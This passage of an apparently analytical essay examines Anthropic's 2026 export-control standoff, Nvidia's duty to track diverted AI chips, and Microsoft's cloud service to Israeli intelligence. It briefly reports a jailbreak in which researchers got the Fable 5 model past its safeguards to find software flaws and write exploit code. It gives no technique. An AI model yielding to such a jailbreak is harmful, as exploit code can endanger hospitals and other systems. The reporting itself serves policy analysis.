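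| From (2026) | Who could use Fable | Who could use the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations |
| September | The public | A set of US organisations |
| October | The public | Applicants who pass Anthropic's checks |

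The September row refers to Mythos 5.1. The technology site tbreak reported that Anthropic again limited the launch to American organisations. The strongest version is now Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as open to vetted organisations through the company's verification programmes. The rules of the programme for security teams set no nationality requirement, and Anthropic accepts a passport or national identity card as proof of identity, so a foreign hospital or software maintainer can apply. Neither document gives the number of foreign users, so it is hard to tell how far access abroad has caught up with access in America.

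### Was the danger serious enough?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials feared that hostile users would get the model to do the same. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) mentions military intelligence users in China and Russia in particular.

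Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the company resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government had spent hours begging the company to cooperate and imposed the controls only as "a last resort" (quoted in Bracy).

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak,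 so a government that recalled a model over one narrow jailbreak would have to stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

The tests are good evidence that this jailbreak added little to the danger, but much weaker evidence about the next one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. An official who had just seen one bypass, three days after the launch, could not be sure by the end of the afternoon how far it went. A short pause is also much easier to reverse than an attack on a power grid.

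That is a reasonable argument for switching Fable 5 off for everyone for a few days, but a weak one for barring people by nationality, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak too. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, so the government may have used the power it already had rather than one that suited the danger. The argument is weaker still for Mythos 5, since the Amazon report concerned Fable's safeguards, and the vetted defenders using Mythos had no need to get around them.

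As part of the settlement, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding. The company says government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

### What the excluded governments and defenders said

The European Commission called the new models' risks "a shared challenge" and said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model and no longer could. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". In Canada, Aidan Gomez,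 a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*).

The EU negotiated with Washington instead of with the company. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had lost access. The law professor Théodore Christakis disputes the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since the shutdown also hit American customers, but a hospital that loses its protection is equally exposed whether or not anyone meant to harm it.

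Bracy describes a letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. They also wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The second point weakens the first. If other models do nearly as well, the order prevented few attacks, but defenders also lost less because of it.

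### Does a state owe more to its own hospitals?

The complaint about discrimination holds only if the United States should not simply put Americans first. Most people think a government owes its own citizens more than it owes foreigners. Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, accepts this for an unusual reason. He argues that special duties are devices for assigning general duties to particular agents and have no moral force of their own. In his view, everyone has a duty to protect people, but the work goes better when it is divided, and national borders are one way to divide it.

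A hospital does something similar when it assigns each patient to a doctor. Dr Patel owes more time to her own patients than to Dr Jones's, but not because hers matter more. If Dr Jones falls ill, another doctor has to see his patients. Goodin makes the same point about refugees, arguing that other states must help them because the state assigned to protect them has failed. The special duty gets all its force from the general one, so general considerations can also override it.

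On this view, the United States may usually look after American hospitals first because Britain looks after British ones, but this is fair only as long as Britain can do so. Unlike a refugee, a British hospital in June 2026 had a state that was willing to protect it and had a capable cyber agency. But that state lacked one particular tool, and the United States controlled access to it.

How much this harmed the hospital depends on what else it could use. OpenAI had already offered its restricted security model to large British banks, and other models could find many of the same flaws. But OpenAI held back the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request, and gave it first to partners the government had approved. A foreign hospital that changed supplier was therefore still subject to decisions made in Washington. A hospital in a poor country with no cyber agency had an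 even stronger claim, because its own state could offer it very little.

Dividing people by nationality works especially badly for software, because a program's users can be in any country. Suppose a Dutch volunteer maintains a program that American hospitals use to store X-rays. If the United States bars her from using the model that could find a flaw in her code, the flaw also stays in the software those hospitals use.

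Some philosophers reject Goodin's account and think fellow citizens matter more to us in their own right, so they could defend a much stronger preference for American hospitals. But that preference is a reason to help your own people first, and the US government went further by stopping a willing company from helping anyone else. A father at the pond may throw his rope to his own son first, but he may not hold back a second rescuer who is on her way to another child, unless her rescue would put people in danger. So even for someone who puts compatriots first, justifying the order requires evidence that vetted foreign defenders were dangerous, and the jailbreak report was not about them.

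### What a company still owes when the law stops it from helping

Anthropic had no duty to give foreign hospitals its models while the order was in force. Nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do, and although Anthropic could have broken the law, it had good reasons to comply. Officials might have known something that it did not, and the ban looked temporary. Also, if a developer ignores the government whenever its own tests are reassuring, nobody can stop it when the tests are wrong.

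It still had its other duties to them. Suppose a man promises to drive his neighbour to dialysis and then loses his licence. He no longer has to drive her, but he should ring her at once and help her find a taxi.

Anthropic published its statement the same evening, with an apology to customers. But a hospital halfway through checking its systems also needs to know which ones nobody has checked. Some users may not have known they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies could be using it inside their internal tools or sales platforms. A notice to Anthropic's direct customers reaches these indirect dependants only if those customers pass it on.

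Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next best public model, stayed available throughout as a weaker substitute. Later figures suggest how good such a substitute can be. In a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 81.3%. At those rates, a defender with the weaker model would find about nine-tenths as many flaws. The gap may have been wider in June, and a model whose safeguards make it refuse security work is a poor substitute. A company that offers the weaker model should therefore relax that model's safeguards for foreign defenders it has vetted, if the law allows.

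Anthropic could also share what its models found. As the company describes it, the order barred foreigners from using the models. It did not obviously stop Anthropic's American staff from scanning a German maintainer's code and sending her a report, though lawyers would have to check whether any findings counted as exports. American partners could do the same, since Anthropic had loosened their confidentiality agreements in May. If an American hospital finds a flaw in a records system that a Canadian hospital also uses, warning the Canadian hospital protects its patients without giving anyone abroad the model. Sharing findings may be the most useful thing a barred company can do, and the government's reasons for the order hardly apply to it.

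Finally, a company that thinks an order is mistaken should contest it. Anthropic objected in public, sent technical staff to Washington and negotiated until the government lifted the controls. It would probably have done this even without a sense of duty, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Foreign hospitals waiting for Mythos 5 mattered far less to its revenue, so its treatment of them is better evidence of whether it was acting from duty. It said it was working to restore their access, but two months later it launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only.

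### Inviting people to rely on you

Anthropic had encouraged some of these foreigners to depend on it shortly before the order. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that EU institutions still had no access to Mythos in May. Around the end of that month, the company told the European Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, ten days before the order, Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion. The new members came from countries including Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan, according to a Financial Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. Canada's government also gained access in June.

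The invitation changed what Anthropic owed ENISA. Before that, ENISA could at most ask for help as one of many organisations in need. Afterwards, it could reasonably assign staff to the project and put off buying other tools. Goodin argues that promises bind because people who build plans on what you have told them become vulnerable to you, and that fits this case well. ENISA would have had a claim on Anthropic even if other companies had offered an equally good model, because it had stopped looking for one.

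This doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the foreign partners out, since ten days of access to a strong model are better than none. But it should have told them that it might have to withdraw access, so that they would keep their earlier systems in working order. Anthropic had some reason to expect trouble, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March and the White House had considered requiring the government to vet models before release. Still, no American government was known to have used export controls in this way before, so it would be harsh to blame the company for failing to predict them.

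After the June 2026 directive, the firm can't claim to be surprised if this happens again. When it gives a foreign hospital access to a model, it should warn the hospital that a government may end that access overnight, and it should hand over each finding as soon as it is ready instead of at the end of a project. Customers can also protect themselves. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises companies to plan for models becoming unavailable.

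### Does a lawful order shift the whole responsibility to the state?

Anthropic would be mostly right to argue that the government was responsible for the consequences of barring foreigners from using a model between 12 and 30 June. Officials, not the company, had the lawful authority to decide, and voters can remove officials who get it wrong. But a nurse in Leeds can't vote in American elections, so she has to rely on her own government to object on her behalf and on the company to do whatever the order still allows.

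The order also doesn't fully explain what happened, because it never required Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic did so because it couldn't tell which users were American. That is a good justification for Fable, which had a huge number of public users, but a weaker one for Glasswing, which had only about 200 member organisations. Some of them could perhaps have certified which of their staff were US nationals, though probably not at short notice on a Friday evening.

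Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5 may also have contributed to foreign defenders losing Mythos 5. If the company had agreed, the government might have left Mythos 5 alone, but nobody outside the talks knows whether officials would have accepted that. Refusing was defensible if the company believed the jailbreak was trivial, but it should have weighed the risk to the defenders as well as the harm to Fable's users.

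The claim is weakest for the period after 30 June. According to Anthropic, the government had lifted the controls on both models, yet foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. If another legal restriction kept them out, the government was still mainly responsible. If the government had only asked, Anthropic could have refused, and it shares the responsibility for agreeing. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether the delay was a legal requirement or a request. A German hospital still waiting in August was entitled to know, so that it could decide whether to press the German government or Anthropic for access.

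## Nvidia and diverted chips: must a supplier find out where its products go?

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Diversion means getting such chips to buyers or places that the rules forbid. A buyer can take a chip across a border without Nvidia ever finding out. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Anthropic could switch the models off, but Nvidia has no such control over a chip it has sold.

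The people at risk are third parties whom nobody can name, such as the future targets of a weapon or police system trained on smuggled chips. OpenAI's staff had read a user's messages about violence and Anthropic had a list of software flaws, but Nvidia says it didn't know where the diverted chips were going. How far that excuses Nvidia depends on how hard it would have been to find out.

### What Nvidia said about smuggling

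In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that he pointed out that an Nvidia Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, and said buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he now believed people were smuggling computers that contained Nvidia's chips. He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He had planned to tell senators that the company never knowingly sold advanced chips to firms that diverted them, according to *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (CBS News, 2026).

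The product's weight was a poor argument against the risk of smuggling, since thieves smuggle cars that weigh about two tonnes. Nvidia's accounts also gave it a reason to ask where its chips were going. Caro notes that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 financial year, but less than 2% of revenue came from goods shipped there. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. That may be true of nearly all of them, but it means Nvidia could learn very little from an invoice about where a chip had gone.

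A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Lawmakers are also investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he denies sharing sensitive information.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia knew more about tracking than it admitted in public. He co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters check where advanced chips end up. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*,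 2026). But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Only Foster, who wants his bill to pass, has described these conversations. He says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't answer the magazine's questions. But his account fits with other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia and the association may also both have been honest, because a check that is easy for Nvidia may be hard for a smaller chipmaker, and one that works in ten data centres may fail across a thousand.

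If Nvidia did know that its trade association was wrong, it should have said so. Lawmakers depend on the company to tell them what its chips can do, much as clients, in Goodin's account, depend on professionals whose work they can't judge. Nvidia would have risked little more than an argument with fellow members by correcting the association, so a duty to correct it is easier to defend than a duty to track chips.

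### How the Chip Security Act would check on a chip

The bill allows several kinds of check. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose between them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

| Type of check | What happens | How a smuggler might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspectors visit a data centre and count its chips | Borrow chips for the day of the visit |
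| Attestation | A company declares where its chips are | Lie |
| Location signal | A chip signals its location when it comes online | Keep the chip offline or tamper with it |

Audits need not be expensive. Suppose a data centre has bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. An operator allowed to pick the 30 chips would show only ones it still has. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, adds that the March text mentions "periodic" audits, and that an operator that knows the date can prepare.

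A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. A server in Singapore sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

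A fast reply therefore shows that the chip isn't in China, unless someone has stolen its key. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause delays. Using several servers helps, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China.

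A smuggler can also keep a chip off the internet. The March text therefore requires a report to the Commerce Department if a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be and a reasonable time for repairs has passed. If 2,000 chips in one warehouse stop responding, someone should inspect the warehouse.

Checking a chip's location does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

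The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. It was one of three export-control bills in the final House text of the annual defence bill, which a senior Republican released on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. The March version would make checks compulsory within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in an earlier draft.

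### What are the objections to tracking?

Nvidia has warned that tracking could create security holes. In 2025 it wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way round a product's normal security. Nvidia's argument is strong against a secret switch that lets a US official turn off a chip in another country, but much weaker against a location check that the buyer knows about and that gives nobody control of the chip. Even an open check adds software that may contain flaws, and a list of chip locations would be useful to thieves and hostile armies.

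The argument would apply better to the law Foster plans to propose next year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect, which would be close to having an off switch.

Tracking may also make customers trust Nvidia less. Fortune (2025) reports that Chinese regulators summoned the company in summer 2025 over claims that it could already locate its chips and disable them remotely. Buyers in friendly countries have reason to worry too, because the US government cut them off from two AI models in June 2026. Tracking would protect nobody if these buyers switched to untracked chips, but they would have few good alternatives, because the Act would cover advanced chips from any company that exports them from the United States.

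The direct cost seems low, because Nvidia already has a free tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The tool uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that Nvidia is setting up a national security team.

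Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared chips with parcels. "Amazon can tell you where a package is at any given moment," he told the Financial Times, as quoted by 3DTested. The comparison makes tracking look easier than it is, because a smuggler will try to defeat the tracker, while everyone who handles a parcel wants it to arrive.

The larger costs fall on customers. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Suppose a hypothetical provider earns $100 million, including $60 million from Chinese customers. If its other business stays the same, it has to cut its Chinese revenue to about $38 million, losing more than a fifth of its total revenue. Some of those customers may have broken no rule. A location check is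 much less harmful because it affects an honest provider only when something goes wrong.

It is least clear whom tracking protects. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows senators of both parties talking mainly about American national security. Elizabeth Warren, for example, objected to letting China's military use American AI against Americans. But a smuggled chip may be used to guide a missile, recommend videos or read X-rays in a Chengdu hospital. A tracker can't distinguish these uses, and if it keeps chips out of China, it prevents all of them. Beijing, which has its own interests to defend, calls the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

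Nvidia's duty to future victims requires some reason to think that diverted chips make serious harm more likely. The fact that a chip has reached China isn't enough. The added risk is easy to show when the buyer has links to an army. When the buyer is unknown, the risk from each chip is small, although the risk from 100,000 chips may be large. Nvidia's duty to comply with export law is simpler because it doesn't depend on what each chip does.

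### When is ignorance an excuse?

Nvidia didn't track where its chips went, but millions of other companies didn't track Nvidia's chips either. *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology* (Moellendorf, 2021) discusses a similar puzzle about a wheel that falls off a car. The wheel would have stayed on if the mechanic had tightened the bolts, but also if the dishwasher in the restaurant next door had tightened them. We hold only the mechanic responsible, because tightening them was her duty. Likewise, anyone who blames diversion on Nvidia's failure to track its chips has to show that tracking them was Nvidia's duty.

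The philosopher Holly Smith described cases of this kind in 1983. In one, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes, unaware of a danger he would have known about if he had read his medical journal. Smith separated the earlier failure to learn from the later harmful act done in ignorance. The doctor meant well when he gave the oxygen, so if he is to blame, it is at least partly for not reading the journal.

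Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, sets a stricter test, arguing that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. A doctor who honestly thought the journal was a waste of time might then escape blame. To apply Rosen's test to Nvidia, we would need to know whether anyone there decided not to look despite thinking that the company should, and no public evidence settles that.

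Rosen's test is reasonable for deciding how angry to be with a person, but it is too lenient for deciding what a company has to do. Under it, a firm would benefit from hiring managers who never wonder where its products go. American law is stricter about deliberate ignorance. Courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. Official guidance on export rules also tells companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them.

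A supplier's duty to find out where its products go should be stronger when the possible harm is more serious or the warning signs are clearer, and weaker when checking is more burdensome. Suppose a new company in Malaysia orders 5,000 chips for a building with enough electricity to run 500. Nvidia could notice the mismatch without any tracking technology and ask to see the electricity contract before shipping. If it didn't ask, it could hardly claim later that it had no way of knowing.

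By May 2025 Nvidia had warning signs. Export controls had made smuggling profitable, and Foster told Reuters that month that there were already credible reports of it, some of them not public. He also said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* mentions two sources who said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was using similar technology for its own AI chips. Huang should have asked his staff to look for evidence of smuggling before he reassured the public that there was none, though this doesn't show that he was lying.

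Nvidia has another defence. "Our products are general purpose platforms intended for socially beneficial purposes," NVIDIA (2024) wrote in a statement about its responsibilities. This defence has some merit. A kitchen knife maker can't ask every buyer what he plans to cut, and a chip has far more uses than a knife. Nvidia shouldn't have to read its customers' programs to find out whether they are designing drugs or drones.

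But a chip's many possible uses are only an excuse for not knowing how people use it, not where it is. The export rules mostly concern destinations and buyers, which Nvidia can check without knowing what any program does.

In the same statement, Nvidia says it takes "appropriate action" if it discovers that a customer is breaking its terms. Without a duty to check, that promise commits the company to very little, because the less it checks, the fewer violations it will have to act on. A duty to check removes this incentive to avoid finding out, as it does for OpenAI with its users' conversations.

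### Must a firm build an ability it lacks?

In May 2025 Nvidia probably couldn't tell whether a particular chip was in Johor or Shenzhen, and perhaps nobody else could either. It therefore didn't have the sole capacity to locate its chips, only the means to develop that ability. The two are easy to confuse, because "only Nvidia could have done it" sounds true of both.

Nvidia might have been at fault for having no way to locate a chip, even though it wasn't at fault for then failing to find it. Similarly, a lifeguard who can't swim does nothing wrong by staying out of a rough sea, but he should have learned to swim before he took the job.

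The lifeguard chose a role that requires swimming. If the man at the pond is just passing by, a general duty of rescue doesn't require him to own a rope. But if a child falls into the pond every week, he walks past it daily, and a rope costs £10, the general duty alone gives him a strong reason to buy one, unless somebody else already has. If he also owns the pond and sells tickets to it, he has to buy the rope or put up a fence.

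Nvidia is more like the owner than the passer-by. People repeatedly smuggle its chips, it earns money from selling them, and it knows them better than anyone else. Expense and the risk of misuse limit its duty. Nvidia would not have to redesign every chip at ruinous expense to catch a handful of smugglers, but Fleet Intelligence suggests that a basic check costs far less. A new ability could also do harm if misused, which is a good reason to build a location check but leave out an off switch.

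Without a limit of this kind, a duty to acquire abilities would be far too demanding. Given enough money and time, Nvidia could also learn to make malaria vaccines. It should learn to locate chips first because the chips are its own products.

Governments and resellers could also help catch smugglers, governments by sending inspectors and resellers by keeping better records. But Nvidia can make others cooperate, because demand for its chips exceeds supply. It now reportedly requires neoclouds to hand over their customer lists before it allocates any chips. This power over other companies is leverage, which a UN standard treats as one basis for deciding what a business must do about harm that others cause.

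The speed of these changes counts against Nvidia. Within about a month in late 2026, it demanded customer lists, reportedly set a revenue threshold and announced compulsory tracking. New government rules and a scandal pushed it to act, and it may not have dared to impose such terms alone in 2025. But it evidently could have asked its customers where the chips were without years of research.

### Young's social connection model

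The trade in smuggled chips also depends on companies that may each have obeyed the law. Nvidia designs the chips, a factory makes them, a reseller ships them and a data centre may pass them on. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for such cases while thinking about sweatshops. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is to blame if workers die. But the brands that demand low prices and the shoppers who buy the shirts also help keep such factories in business, usually without committing a crime.

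Young called the usual approach the liability model. People using it look back at a harm to find out who caused it or culpably failed to prevent it, in order to punish those responsible or make them pay. She thought this worked for the factory owner but not for the shopper, whose shirt no one can trace to a particular injury. Under her social connection model, as Moellendorf explains, everyone whose actions contribute to a process with unjust results shares responsibility for it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame. It requires people to work together to change the process.

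Not everyone has to do the same amount. Young suggested four considerations: a person's *power* to influence the process, their *privilege* in benefiting from it, their *interest* in changing it, and their *collective ability*, meaning their access to groups that can already act together. The table applies these to four kinds of company, assuming none is knowingly helping smugglers.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
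|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | High: decides who gets chips and can add a location check | High: earns the most from sales | Mixed: smuggling adds sales but brings scandals and stricter laws | High: can set terms for hundreds of customers |
| Chip maker, such as TSMC | Moderate: could press designers, but doesn't choose their customers | High: gets paid for every chip it makes | Low, unless governments restrict its orders | Moderate: works with almost all the designers |
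| Reseller | High over its own shipments, low over the trade | Modest: earns a margin on each sale | High if honest, because smugglers undercut it | Low alone, higher through a trade body |
| Data-centre operator | High on its own site, where it can count the chips | Moderate: earns rent from the chips | High if it fears losing its supply | Moderate: can agree on audits with other operators |

Nvidia has the largest share of responsibility on this account, mainly because of its power. TSMC's share is harder to judge because it profits from nearly every advanced AI chip but deals with designers and may never learn a reseller's name. It could ask designers to include a location check, but it couldn't run the check itself. A small reseller has little influence on the trade, yet it may be the first to notice that a customer's address is an empty shop.

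Interest is the least useful of the four here. Young thought that victims should share responsibility too, because they have the most to gain from change, and sweatshop workers can form a union. People who may one day be targets of a weapon whose AI was trained on smuggled chips have an even stronger interest, but they don't know they will be targets and can't organise.

Critics object that the model gives too little guidance on who must do what. Moellendorf finds it unclear what counts as contributing. In the financial crisis of 2008, no single mortgage default was needed for the market to collapse, so it is hard to say what any one borrower contributed. It is just as hard to say what a reseller contributed if smugglers could easily have used another. The model also has no rule for weighing its four considerations, so it can't settle whether Nvidia must fit every chip with a location check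 by next summer or only has to stop lobbying against such checks.

Young's defenders can reply that she was offering questions for people to ask themselves, not a formula. The objection is also weaker for chips than for shirts or mortgages, because there are few companies involved and serial numbers make it possible to follow a chip from factory to data centre. This makes the work fairly easy to assign. Nvidia can build the location check and refuse to supply anyone who won't run it. Operators can run it and let inspectors in, resellers can record every buyer, and TSMC can press other designers to adopt the same check. This reply works, but Young's model explains only why all of these companies must do something, and we assign each job by looking at who can do it most easily.

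Martha Nussbaum raised another difficulty in her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). If responsibility is only about what to do next, a company can neglect it for ten years and still face no blame. Nussbaum argued that people who fail to do their share do become blameworthy over time. That seems right for Nvidia. It need not take the blame for the first chip smuggled into China, but if Foster's account is accurate, it can fairly take some for the time when it knew how to check and chose not to require checks.

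## Microsoft and surveillance of Palestinians: a cloud provider's power to withdraw service

A cloud provider owns the machines its customers use, so it can cut a customer off, whereas Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that had reportedly stored the phone calls of millions of Palestinians on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The people recorded were third parties, and most of them probably didn't know that Microsoft held their conversations. Before Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings to a competitor, so it is unclear whether the cutoff protected anyone.

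### From the Guardian's report to the 2026 complaints

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's report, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and it began storing the calls of millions when it started using Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

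The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were phone calls, that would be roughly 36 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. But other army units also used Azure, and the documents don't show how much of the data was Unit 8200's.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said colleagues searched the recordings for an excuse to arrest someone when they lacked a good reason. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

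Microsoft first investigated after complaints from employees and press reports. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

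Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, states that the company still provides software, cloud services, help against hackers and AI services such as translation. The summary contains no new findings, but in it Microsoft promises five reforms, including stricter reviews before national-security contracts and an anonymous channel for worried employees.

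A month earlier, Microsoft had announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was "stepping down" (The National, 2026). Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* links his departure to an internal investigation into other military units and into whether local managers had been open with headquarters. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal groups accused Microsoft of breaking its promise to publish its full factual findings. In a letter described in Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the coalition also alleges that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide and war crimes in Gaza, which Israel denies committing.

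Much of the story is disputed. Microsoft says it worked with Unit 8200 on cybersecurity and didn't know about the recordings. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had stored or processed any data for it, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the files, so the company has never confirmed what was in them or whether they led to any airstrikes.

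### What a cloud provider can see

Microsoft could see how much cloud storage Israel's Ministry of Defense bought, in which country, and which AI services it used. It also had its own staff's emails with the ministry. But it had promised not to look at the content the ministry stored in its cloud, and it had no means of seeing content when the ministry ran Microsoft's software on the ministry's own servers.

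The promise is worth keeping because hospitals rely on it to protect patients' records and newspapers rely on it to protect their sources. If Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever someone made a serious accusation, governments would soon make accusations against newspapers to get their files opened.

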